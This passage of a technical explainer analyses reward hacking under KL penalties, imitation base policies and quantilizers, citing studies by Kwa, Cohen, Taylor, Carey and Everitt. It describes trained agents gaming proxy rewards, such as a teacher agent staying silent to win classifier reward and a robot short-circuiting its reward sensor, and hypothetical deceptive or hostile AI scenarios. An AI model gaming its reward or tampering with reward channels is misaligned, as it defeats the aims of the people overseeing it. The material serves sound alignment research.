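When the tails are thinner than every exponential, as a bell curve's are, the optimum weights each response by exp(U/β), where the proxy reward U is the true reward V plus an error X. This weight equals exp(V/β)·exp(X/β). If X and V are independent, the second factor cancels from the average of V, so the average true reward is exactly what training on V itself would have given at the same β. If V and X also follow bell curves, with variances s² and σ², training raises the average of V by s²/β and that of X by σ²/β. Even when the error has nine times the variance of the true reward, a tenth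 of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward.

Independence requires that overrated responses are no worse than others on average. The three-answer example breaks this condition because the only answer with an error also has by far the lowest true reward. Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models break it too. They suggest that this explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall under optimisation even though reward models appear to be light-tailed. Independence could fail if responses that exploit an error also have features that people dislike.

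### Selecting for a high proxy reward

To check whether the trouble is peculiar to KL, Kwa and colleagues analysed a model of optimisation that does not use it. They took the base policy's distribution, kept only outcomes with U ≥ t and asked what happens to the average true reward as t rises. This could describe an agent that picks at random among all actions it rates as good enough. With X and V independent, they proved two results:

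- If X is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the average of V returns to its base value.
- If the tail of X is thinner than every exponential and V has no upper limit, the average of V grows without limit.

The difference comes from how quickly the probability of extreme values falls. Among normally distributed values at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are also at least five above it. A high total is then most likely to combine some error with some true reward. With a tail of 1/t², a quarter of the values above t are also above 2t, however large t is. A very high total then usually comes from one extreme component, which is the error if the error has the heavier tail. The true reward V keeps roughly its ordinary distribution, because the error is almost as likely to exceed t as to exceed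 t minus a typical V.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) independently reached a similar conclusion in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines whether Goodhart's law takes a weak form, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, or a strong form, in which it is harmful.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption in this work. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* argued that a proxy usually fails by working in familiar situations and breaking down in others. An expert may judge ordinary research proposals well, but a proposal written with superhuman skill at manipulation would do more than add random noise to the expert's verdict. The authors agreed that independence was a strong assumption, and their follow-up example shows how dropping it can change the result. Suppose the true reward V and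 the error X follow independent bell curves with variances 1 and 4. Selecting for a high proxy reward U then raises the average V without limit. If X is then set to zero whenever V is outside the range from −1 to 1, the proxy becomes more accurate. But for large t, almost every outcome above the threshold has an ordinary V and a huge error, because errors that large are far more common than equally large values of V. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average true reward as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, since a higher V leaves less for the error to make up, but with either value the average no longer rises without limit.

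*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses two cases without assuming that the goal and the error are independent. In the first, both follow bell curves and may be correlated. As long as the goal has the larger variance, selecting for a high proxy raises the goal without limit, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected outcomes falls to zero. In the second, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and the error has a power-law tail, with large errors most likely where the goal is low. Selection then drives the goal towards zero, its minimum. For example, if the chance of an error above m is 1/m², selecting for a proxy above 100 leaves an average goal of about 0.0001. With this dependence, a thinner power-law tail makes the goal fall faster, so the danger can't be judged from the weight of the tail alone.

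### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens and 16,000 shorter sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores on random text looked normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on the Llama text. An outlier made the distribution of Starling's scores on random text ambiguous. The Llama text matters more because the theorems concern the distribution of rewards under a plausible base policy.

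Random samples give little information about the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme Starling scores. The best one they found scored only modestly higher than ordinary text and was extremely unlikely under Llama. A policy that used it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain about 0.026 in average reward, whereas catastrophic Goodhart requires a large gain in reward from a small divergence. But the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. A model with a limited context has finitely many inputs, so its scores cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The practical question is whether they follow a heavy-tailed curve up to very large values.

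Later work has not found naturally heavy tails in standard reward models either. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, describe commonly used open models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated a separate tail for each of 500 prompts and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But they scaled rewards to between 0 and 1, so "heavy" here means that many responses score near the maximum, which is different from a heavy tail in the usual sense.

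Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of a heavy tail by altering the scores from a small proxy reward model. They raised the size of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which stretches the extremes without changing the ranking of responses. They then trained a language model of 1.5 billion parameters on the altered scores. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the base policy, while the proxy score kept rising. With penalties based on Rényi divergences, which are related to KL but give more weight to large likelihood ratios, the stronger model's score typically rose and levelled off. They saw the same pattern when the high scores came from deliberate attacks on a reward model.

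This fits the theory, but the experiment changed more than the tail. The researchers kept β at 1 throughout, and raising scores to the eighth power turns a 3 into 6,561, so the KL penalty also became much weaker relative to the highest rewards. The Rényi divergences they used are never smaller than KL for the same policy, so at equal β they are also stronger penalties, which may explain some of the improvement.

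The KL penalty can still be useful with ordinary rewards. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on a standard proxy reward performed much better with the penalty than without it. It became unnecessary only after the researchers fine-tuned the reward model to be pessimistic. Kwa and colleagues expect heavy tails to become more likely as rewards come to depend on open-ended real-world outcomes. For current systems, errors correlated with low true reward seem a more pressing problem than heavy tails.

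### When the base policy is an imitator

A language model's base policy imitates the people who wrote its training data. Cohen and colleagues argue that a policy can stay close to this imitator without staying close to the people.

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so two policies can both be close to a third and infinitely far from each other. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but a model trained to imitate them takes it 0.5% of the time. Imitation training minimises the divergence of the person from the imitator, which here is only 0.005 nats. A new policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person. The imitator can end up like this because its training barely penalises leaving a small chance of actions people never take, although it strongly penalises ruling out actions they do take.

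In the three-answer example, suppose that trusted people would never give the hack, and that its base probability of 0.1% only reflects the imitator's uncertainty. Any policy that ever hacks then has an infinite KL divergence from the people's behaviour. But a policy that always hacks has a divergence of only log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the imitator. For that divergence to exceed 20 nats, the imitator would have to give the hack a probability below about 2 in a billion.

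Cohen and colleagues argue that a good imitator will often leave such openings:

1. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator cannot rule out many actions that the people it imitates would never take.
2. Reinforcement learning can find these actions and make them much more likely.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple, in the sense that a short program can describe them ("search for whatever earns the most reward").
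4. An imitator that favours simple explanations will be especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

They prove a version of this for an idealised Bayesian imitator, whose prior covers every computable hypothesis about how people act and halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of program length. For any hypothesis and any event that has never happened before, there is a second hypothesis that makes the same predictions until the event occurs, then predicts reward-seeking behaviour. Past data cannot favour either hypothesis, because the event has not yet happened. If the second program is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. After the event, switching to the reward-seeking policy therefore adds at most Δ·log 2, or about 0.69Δ nats, of KL divergence over the rest of the agent's life.

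Δ covers the code for the search and descriptions of the proxy reward, the event and the target level of reward. It does not depend directly on the amount of training data. As the data grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

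By the same argument, the reward-seeking policy never makes a course of action more than 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator does. A cap on the likelihood ratio would therefore also fail to exclude it unless the cap were below 2^Δ. A total variation limit is worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that gain probability are those that maximise the proxy, even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. In the three-answer example, a limit of 0.1 would let training move ten percentage points of probability from the ordinary answer to the hack, lowering the average true reward from 0.094 to −0.41. A KL penalty at least rules out any action to which the base policy gives zero probability.

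### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. Mixtral was also the agent's base policy. A separate classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent's total reward was the sum of these scores over a 256-token conversation. The researchers first tried an ordinary KL penalty, but it no longer restrained the agent once the agent had found a strategy with a high enough reward. They then capped the agent's divergence from the base policy at 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation.

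The agents learned to stay silent as the teacher. Silence tends to get an empty reply, which the classifier scores as neutral, at 0.5, and empty turns are so short that many of them fit into one conversation. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. After that, Mixtral also assigned high probability to continued silence, so staying silent added almost nothing to the divergence. The agents with a KL budget of 20 nats also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for even more replies.

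A budget of 10 nats corresponds to making a behaviour about 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agents were further from real human behaviour than the budget suggests. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as a judge, preferred the untrained base model to the 20-nat agents in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agents in 84.7%.

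When conversations were longer but the total KL budget was the same, the share of the teacher's turns that were silent stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents, even though the divergence per token was lower. The researchers therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence rather than the average per token.

The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can push an imitator into simple, unhuman behaviour with little KL penalty. It does not test the claim that high-reward policies are simple because they seek reward, since silence would be simple under any reward. It was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. The published version (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) still described current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure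 exactly.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy as a remedy. Their *pessimistic* imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about how the trusted person acts and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set assigns it. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 5%, 2% and zero, the action gets zero. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

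If the correct hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person would. The KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as the divergence from the person, so a limit on the first also holds for the second. The imitator gives zero probability to anything the person would never do, so the KL limit forbids it. The set can be made large enough to include the correct hypothesis with any desired probability below 1. Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda proved earlier that the cubed probability of asking for help has a finite sum over all time, so requests become rare.

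Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis. Tying a system to human behaviour also limits what it can achieve. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader said the plan fails once someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that extrapolating from past rewards has limits too, so imitation may be no more restrictive. The first reader answered that people can often recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even when it took steps they would never have thought of.

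## Quantilizers and the cap on likelihood ratios

In each of the failures above, training makes some behaviour hundreds or even millions of times as likely as it was under the base policy, but the KL penalty for this is small. A quantilizer caps that factor. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the design in 2015 as an alternative to agents that always take the action with the highest expected score.

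*New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would instead pick at random from, say, the best 10% of the strategies a human trader might use. The ranking favours profitable strategies, and sampling from human behaviour makes bizarre ones unlikely. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. Designers need to trust the collection of strategies as a whole, but not any particular strategy in it.

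Taylor's proposal is a formal version of *satisficing*, accepting any action that is good enough. One objection to satisficing is that building a maximiser is a very effective way to reach almost any threshold. A quantilizer limits this risk if the base policy rarely builds one. If the base policy builds a maximiser once in a million times, a quantilizer that samples from the top 10% does so at most once in 100,000.

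### Definition

Let q be a number above 0 and at most 1. To build a *q-quantilizer*, rank the actions by proxy reward and go down the ranking, adding up their base probabilities until the total reaches q. The action at which this happens is the cutoff. The quantilizer takes action a with probability

- π0(a)/q if a ranks above the cutoff
- whatever probability is left over if a is the cutoff action
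- 0 if a ranks below the cutoff.

Actions with equal proxy reward can go in any order. The leftover probability is at most π0(a)/q, because the base probabilities down to and including the cutoff add up to at least q. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under π0.

At q = 1 the quantilizer is the base policy. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser that chooses only among actions the base policy could take. When q is no larger than the base probability of the top-ranked action, it always takes that action.

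The fraction q is a share of the base policy's probability, not of the number of actions. In the comments on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post on the forum LessWrong, a parent described giving children points for trying new foods and then arguing over which trivial changes make an old food new. The parent asked whether a superintelligence could similarly fill the top 10% with thousands of slight variations on one dangerous action. Another reader answered that the candidates come from a learned approximation of what trusted people do, and the system only picks among them. Listing more variations does not make the base policy more likely to produce them.

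### The cost bound and the optimality proof

Suppose each action has a non-negative cost c(a) that the proxy leaves out, so that V = U − c and the reward error X is c. Taylor's first result is the likelihood-ratio bound from earlier. Because a quantilizer gives no action a probability above π0(a)/q and no cost is negative, its expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base policy. This limit is 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. The bound holds for every non-negative cost function, so designers need not know which actions are costly.

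Taylor's second result is that the q-quantilizer earns the most proxy reward of all policies with this guarantee. The proof has two steps:

1. The guarantee forces the cap. Suppose a policy π takes some action a\* with probability above π0(a\*)/q. Let the hidden cost be 1 for a\* and 0 for everything else. The base policy's expected cost is then π0(a\*), and that of π is π(a\*), which is more than 1/q times as large. So π breaks the guarantee for this cost function.
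2. Under the cap, the quantilizer is best. If a policy gives some probability to one action while a better-ranked action is still below its ceiling, moving probability to the better action raises the average proxy reward. No such move remains once the best actions are all at their ceilings and the probabilities add up to 1, which is the quantilizer.

A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers* argued that this optimality result is the important part of the work, since ordinary RLHF already keeps a policy close to a trusted one. If designers have a safe base policy and know only that the hidden cost is never negative, they might as well quantilize. The reader also noted that KL-constrained training and best-of-n sampling are optimal by other criteria.

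The argument also covers policies that were not designed to meet a particular cap. Let k be the base policy's average hidden cost, and let r be the largest likelihood ratio of some policy. If the whole hidden cost falls on the action with that ratio, the policy's expected cost is r·k. The policy's proxy reward is no higher than that of the quantilizer with q = 1/r, whose expected cost is also at most r·k. So for any policy there is a quantilizer whose guaranteed true reward, E_Q[U] − k/q, is at least as high as the policy's own.

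### The three-answer example

In the running example, the hack (H) and the good answer (G) together make up exactly 10% of the base policy's answers and have the highest proxy rewards. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore gives G 99% of the time and H 1% of the time. Other values of q give these results:

| q | O | G | H | Average U | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.109 | 0.094 |
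| 0.5 | 80% | 19.8% | 0.2% | 0.218 | 0.188 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 1.09 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.005 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.80 | −0.20 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 | −5 |

The best quantilizer raises the true reward from 0.094 to 0.94, while the best KL penalty raises it only to about 0.095. Staying closer to the base policy doesn't explain the difference. The 0.1-quantilizer gives two answers, each ten times as likely as under the base policy, so its KL divergence is log 10, or 2.30 nats. The KL-penalised optimum with the same divergence (β ≈ 1.49) puts about 43% of its probability on the hack, and its average true reward is about −2.05.

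The quantilizer also achieves a higher true reward when both methods have the same maximum likelihood ratio. With β = 2, KL-penalised training makes the hack 122 times as likely, so it accounts for 12.2% of answers, and most of the rest are ordinary. A quantilizer with the same maximum ratio also hacks 12.2% of the time but otherwise always gives the good answer. Its true reward is 0.27, compared with −0.48 for KL-penalised training.

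The example suits quantilizers because the good answer is 99 times as common as the hack under the base policy. If the good answer had a base probability of 0.5%, no value of q would improve on the base policy's average true reward, which would be 0. A quantilizer does not distinguish a good answer from a hack that scores higher, so it relies on hacks being rare among the high-scoring answers.

One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggested sampling from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead of the top 10%. In the example, leaving out the top 0.1% would remove the hack and raise the true reward to 1. But a band with the same share of base probability raises the probability of its actions by the same factor, so the worst-case harm is the same and the proxy reward is lower. Skipping the top helps only if designers have reason to believe that the errors are concentrated there.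 Someone replied in the thread that they doubted it would help much in practice.

### Penalties that do not cap the ratio

Another way to combine imitation with maximisation is to choose the single action with the highest value of

U(a) + λ·log π0(a)

The second term penalises actions that the base policy rarely takes. However, an agent that always takes action a makes it 1/π0(a) times as likely as before, which can be a very large increase. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the problem is worst when actions are continuous, like the force on a robot's joint. The base policy gives zero probability to any exact value, so the likelihood ratio is infinite and the hidden cost has no limit. In the three-answer example, the agent always gives the ordinary answer when λ is above about 1.47 and always hacks when λ is below that, so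 no λ makes it choose the good answer.

This objective looks like the KL-penalised one but lacks a term. Expanding the KL divergence gives

E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖π0) = E_π[U + β·log π0] + β·entropy(π)

where the entropy, the average of −log π, measures how random the policy is. The entropy term is what makes the KL-optimal policy spread its probability over many actions, and its likelihood ratios can stay finite even when actions are continuous. If the proxy reward is bounded, the ratio, exp(U/β)/Z, is bounded too. But the bound depends on the highest proxy reward, so designers do not fix it in advance. In the example, the hack's ratio is 122 at β = 2 and 950 at β = 1.

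The *Rényi divergences* connect the KL penalty with the cap. The divergence of order α, with w as the likelihood ratio, is

D_α(π‖π0) = log(E_π[w^(α−1)])/(α − 1)

The Rényi divergence of order α never decreases as α grows. Zhang and colleagues list its main special cases: KL as α approaches 1, log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio as α goes to infinity. According to the forum post *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, an agent that maximises the proxy reward minus γ times the infinite-order divergence is a quantilizer, with q depending on γ. Finite orders above 1 give policies between this quantilizer and the exponential KL solution, and those policies can still make some actions far more likely than the base policy does.

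The post illustrates the difference with Sudoku. Suppose an AI can solve the puzzles but not in the way a person would, so its imitation of a person rarely solves them. A quantilizer based on this imitator will rarely solve them either, unless q is very small. With a finite order, the AI may solve the puzzle, but there is little assurance that it does so as a person would.

Even at infinite order, a penalty is less safe than a fixed cap. In the three-answer example, the penalised optimum is the base policy when γ is above about 1.43 and the policy that always hacks when γ is below that. No γ selects the 0.1-quantilizer. This happens because the penalty grows with the logarithm of the largest ratio, while the possible harm grows with the ratio itself. Raising the largest ratio from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the possible harm by 100 but adds only 4.6γ to the penalty. Designers can avoid this by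 fixing q directly, or by penalising the largest ratio itself with a coefficient of k, which gives exactly the guarantee E_Q[U] − k/q.

### When hidden effects can also be good

The cost bound assumes that the proxy never underrates an action. Carey defined a *robust reward problem* to test how much depends on this assumption. The problem has a set of actions, a proxy reward, a distribution of human demonstrations that serves as the base policy, and a set of possible hidden effects. The true reward of an action is its proxy reward plus its hidden effect, so the hidden effect is −X. Carey assumes that the hidden effects of the demonstrations average at least −k. This means a teacher may leave something out of the stated reward, but must then demonstrate it adequately. The goal is to find the policy with the highest true reward in the worst case.

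The best policy depends on the range of the hidden effects:

| Hidden effects | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| at most c, with no limit on harm | a quantilizer | E_Q[U] − k/q − (1/q − 1)·c |
| at least −c, with no limit on benefit | maximiser or base policy, whichever guarantees more | max U − c, or E_π0[U] − k |
| no limit in either direction | base policy | E_π0[U] − k |

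With c = 0, the first row is Taylor's result. The formula for a positive c follows from treating the amount by which each hidden effect falls below c as a non-negative cost. This cost averages at most k + c under the base policy, so it averages at most (k + c)/q under the quantilizer.

Even a small possible benefit weakens the guarantee considerably. Suppose hidden benefits of up to 0.1 are possible in the three-answer example, and the base policy's hidden effects still average −0.015. If ordinary answers have the full benefit, they contribute 0.09 to the average, so the other two answers can contribute 0.105 of harm. The 0.1-quantilizer stops giving ordinary answers and multiplies this harm by ten. Its guarantee drops from 0.94 to 0.04, below the 0.094 that imitation guarantees.

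The second row covers tasks where the harm has a limit but the hidden benefit does not. Any policy other than the base policy reduces some action's probability by the largest factor, relative to the base policy. It is therefore a mixture of the base policy and a policy that never takes this neglected action. In the worst case, the neglected action has a large hidden benefit and the others do harm. The base policy then earns E_π0[U] − k and the other policy earns at most max U − c, so the mixture cannot guarantee more than the better of the two. In the example, the harm can reach 15 and maximising guarantees only 10 − 15 = −5, so imitation is better. If no answer could do more than 5 units of hidden harm, maximising would guarantee 5.

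If hidden harms and benefits can be arbitrarily large, any departure from the base policy can be arbitrarily bad. A departure makes some action more likely and another less likely. A huge hidden harm from the first and a huge hidden benefit from the second can cancel out under the base policy, but not after training.

The assumption that hidden effects can only be harmful is reasonable for a narrow task in which the proxy already counts every important benefit and a modest improvement on the demonstrations is enough. It is hard to defend for an autonomous system whose ordinary decisions have far-reaching consequences. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. For instance, if half of all ordinary actions have a hidden effect of +1,000 and the other half −1,000, the base policy breaks even on average, but a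 0.1-quantilizer could take only the harmful actions.

### Carey's experiments

To build approximate quantilizers for three simulated tasks, Carey ranked recorded human attempts by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q and trained a network to imitate those. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page last edited in December 2024, nevertheless describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

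| Task | Recorded attempts | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, in which a car has to climb out of a valley | 901 | distance to the right | fewer time steps |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,835 | forward lean | time upright plus distance travelled |
| Video Pinball | 380 | game score | score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers |

The agents trained on the proxy with reinforcement learning failed as expected. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than these agents on all three tasks.

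The comparison with plain imitation was less favourable. On Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation, but those with larger q were not substantially better. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was Video Pinball, the only task where the theory offers a guarantee (the hidden effect there is never positive), so performance did not follow the theory.

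The guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, and Carey notes that a network trained on a limited number of attempts only approximates one. Keeping the top 1% leaves about 38 attempts on Hopper but only about 4 on Video Pinball, which may explain part of the difference. The experiments show that imitating good demonstrations can avoid the worst reward hacking, but only weakly test the cost bound.

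### Choosing q

When hidden effects can only be harmful, the guarantee is E_Q[U] − k/q. A smaller q raises the average proxy reward but also the possible harm, so the best q depends on how quickly the proxy reward rises towards the top of the ranking. If the proxy is flat, departing from the base policy gains nothing, so q should be 1. If the base policy causes no hidden harm, designers can safely maximise the proxy among the actions it takes.

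A short calculation gives the best value between these extremes. Suppose the quantilizer keeps exactly the actions with a proxy reward above a threshold t, so that q is their total base probability. The guarantee can then be written as

t + (E_π0[max(U − t, 0)] − k)/q

The expectation is the average amount by which the base policy's proxy reward exceeds t, counting actions below t as zero. Lowering the threshold raises the guaranteed true reward as long as the newly admitted actions have a proxy reward above the current guarantee. The best threshold is therefore the t at which this average equals k, and the guaranteed true reward is then t.

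The next table applies this rule to proxy rewards that follow bell curves with mean 0 and to the heavy-tailed proxy reward that exceeds t with probability 1/t² for t ≥ 1.

| Proxy reward under the base policy | Hidden cost k | Best q | Guarantee | Guarantee from imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 82% | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 0.1 | 18% | 0.90 | −0.10 |
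| bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 0.01 | 2.6% | 1.94 | −0.01 |
| bell curve, standard deviation 10 | 0.1 | 2.6% | 19.4 | −0.10 |
| heavy-tailed | 0.1 | 1% | 10 | 1.90 |

If proxy scores follow a bell curve, q depends only on the ratio of the hidden cost to the standard deviation, so multiplying the standard deviation by ten has the same effect as dividing the hidden cost by ten. A heavy tail justifies a smaller q because the top actions score much higher. Unlike the KL penalty, the quantilizer still has a finite optimum with a heavy tail, if the estimate of k is right.

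In the three-answer example, k is 0.015. The rule gives a threshold of 0.94, which admits the good answer and the hack, so q is 0.1. The same q is best for any k between 0.009 and 0.109. Above that range, imitation has the best guarantee. Below it, the rule admits only the hack, because a hack with such a small hidden cost would be better than the good answer. If hidden benefits of up to c are possible, k + c replaces k.

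The main practical difficulty is estimating k. *Embedded Agency* warns that adjusting this kind of parameter will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until a failure that may be sudden. In the example, designers who put k at 0.005 instead of 0.015 would choose q = 0.001 and expect a true reward of at least 5, but they would get −5. Sampling the base policy may not prevent this mistake, because even a large sample can miss the hack, which would make the estimate of k zero.

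## Where quantilizers fail, and sampling methods that resemble them

A quantilizer limits hidden harm to 1/q times what the base policy causes. This limit gives little protection if the base policy is harmful, or if the agent applies it separately to each of many decisions. Best-of-n sampling, which language model developers use widely, has a similar cap and many of the same weaknesses.

### A base policy that already hacks

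Suppose that in the three-answer example the base policy gives the ordinary answer 90% of the time, the good answer 5% and the hack 5%, for an average true reward of −0.2. A 0.1-quantilizer then gives the good answer and the hack equally often, and the average true reward falls to −2.0. The cost bound still holds, because the average hidden cost rises exactly tenfold, from 0.75 to 7.5. If designers knew the base policy's hidden cost, the best choice would be q = 1, which simply imitates the base policy.

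MIRI accepts that quantilization depends strongly on the base policy. A natural choice is a language model trained on human text. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers asking such a model how a good person would carry out a task, sampling many answers and keeping the best. The model might describe someone who wrongly believes they are good. Asking for an extremely capable person adds risks, because that person might invent something useful that also makes engineered pandemics more likely. With enough samples, the best-looking plan could come from the model playing a deceptive AI that poses as a brilliant biologist. The author concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful.

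One reader replied that quantilizers only have to be safer than systems that don't imitate people at all, and thought an unsafe base policy was a bigger problem than the filtering. The guarantee holds as long as the average hidden cost under the base policy is finite, although another reader warned that it disappears if hidden costs have no upper limit. Without a limit, that average is very hard to estimate, because a single rare action can account for most of it.

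### Repeated choices

Quantilizers also behave poorly when they make many decisions in a row. Taylor illustrates this with a game in which a player twice names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount each time. The base policy picks both numbers uniformly at random, and q is 1/8.

- If the agent quantilizes the pair as a whole, it picks at random among pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Each of these becomes 8 times as likely as before.
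- If it quantilizes each choice separately, both numbers are at least 0.875. Each such pair becomes 64 times as likely.

If harm occurs only when both numbers are at least 0.875, separate quantilization multiplies the expected harm by 64.

Over m choices the limit is (1/q)^m, which grows quickly even when q is close to 1. A language model that quantilized every token with q = 0.9 could make a 256-token response about 500 billion times as likely as under the base distribution. To keep the limit at 10 over 100 choices, q would have to be about 0.977 for each choice, which is close to imitation.

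One solution is to quantilize whole plans, as Carey did in the experiments described earlier by treating each complete attempt at a task as one action. However, a long plan is harder to evaluate in advance, and an agent that acts for years would have to choose its entire way of behaving at the start.

Another solution is to assume that harm adds up across choices. If the hidden cost of a pair of choices is the cost of the first plus the cost of the second, separate quantilization multiplies the total by at most 1/q. Taylor shows that this assumption can be dangerous, because harm can lie entirely in the pattern of choices. In Taylor's example, a trading system buys or sells one share every minute, and the base policy does each half the time. Another computer happens to record the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. The trading system could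 then launch a hostile AI by spelling out its code in trades. No single trade would be more than twice as likely as under the base policy, so under the additive assumption the harm could at most double. Taylor does not expect separate quantilization to produce this sequence.

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment theory, extended quantilization to Markov decision processes, in which each action leads to a new state with known probabilities. In Kosoy's version, each state has a known reward R and an unknown penalty that is never negative. Write d_π(s) for the discounted share of time that a policy π spends in state s, d_0(s) for the base policy's share, and k for the largest average penalty that the base policy might incur. The policy with the best guarantee maximises

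E_dπ[R] − k·max over s of d_π(s)/d_0(s)

This has the same form as the earlier guarantee, E_Q[U] − k/q, but the cap now applies to the time spent in each state. If the base policy spends 0.1% of its time in a dangerous state, a policy with a maximum ratio of 10 spends at most 1% there, however many small decisions it makes. Kosoy proved that with ordinary geometric discounting the best policy needs to depend only on the current state, and that an algorithm can compute it in polynomial time. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, that policy may have to select actions at random.

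Kosoy's guarantee assumes that penalties belong to individual states and add up over time. It could cover the trading example only if each state recorded the full history of trades, which would require an astronomical number of states. The guarantee also assumes that the transition probabilities are known.

### Small values of q

Lowering q can raise the proxy reward while the true reward falls, as in the original three-answer example, but difficult tasks give designers a reason to choose small values. If people would find a cure for some disease once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer based on their behaviour needs a q of around one in a billion to find it reliably. But if they would also cause high-scoring disasters more often than that, those disasters can fill the top fraction, and the quantilizer behaves like a maximiser. At q = 0.1, this could happen only if at least 10% of the base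 policy's behaviour were dangerous.

A quantilizer is roughly equivalent to an optimiser that picks the best of about 1/q samples from the base policy. Identifying one sample among a million takes 20 bits, so quantilization roughly amounts to restricting an optimiser to a very short output. This is safer than letting the optimiser use those 20 bits to select among arbitrary computer programs, because they select among things people might do. It takes a lot of computation, since each additional bit doubles the number of samples. A reader of *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggested avoiding this computation by training a second model on the filtered outputs.

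Designers can make a dangerous top fraction less likely by giving the system an easy, safe way to score well. For example, they could reward it for making one paperclip, give no credit for more, and provide wire and a tool for bending it. Many safe strategies would then reach nearly the maximum score. MIRI mentions another idea from Taylor, "targeted-impact" quantilization, which would require low impact only in a chosen domain. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says it is unclear where the improvement would come from, because the resulting algorithm looks the same.

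*Embedded Agency* raises another objection, that quantilization doesn't seem likely to "tile", because a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. The cap on how often it builds a maximiser would help little if the base policy imitated AI engineers, who might build one often.

### Quantilizing with corrupted rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues study agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. They measure performance by *regret*, the true reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. They prove that, without any assumption about which rewards are wrong, every agent's worst-case regret is at least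 half that of the worst agent.

Their quantilizing agent does better under these assumptions, with all rewards between 0 and 1:

- At most a fraction ε of the states have a corrupted reward.
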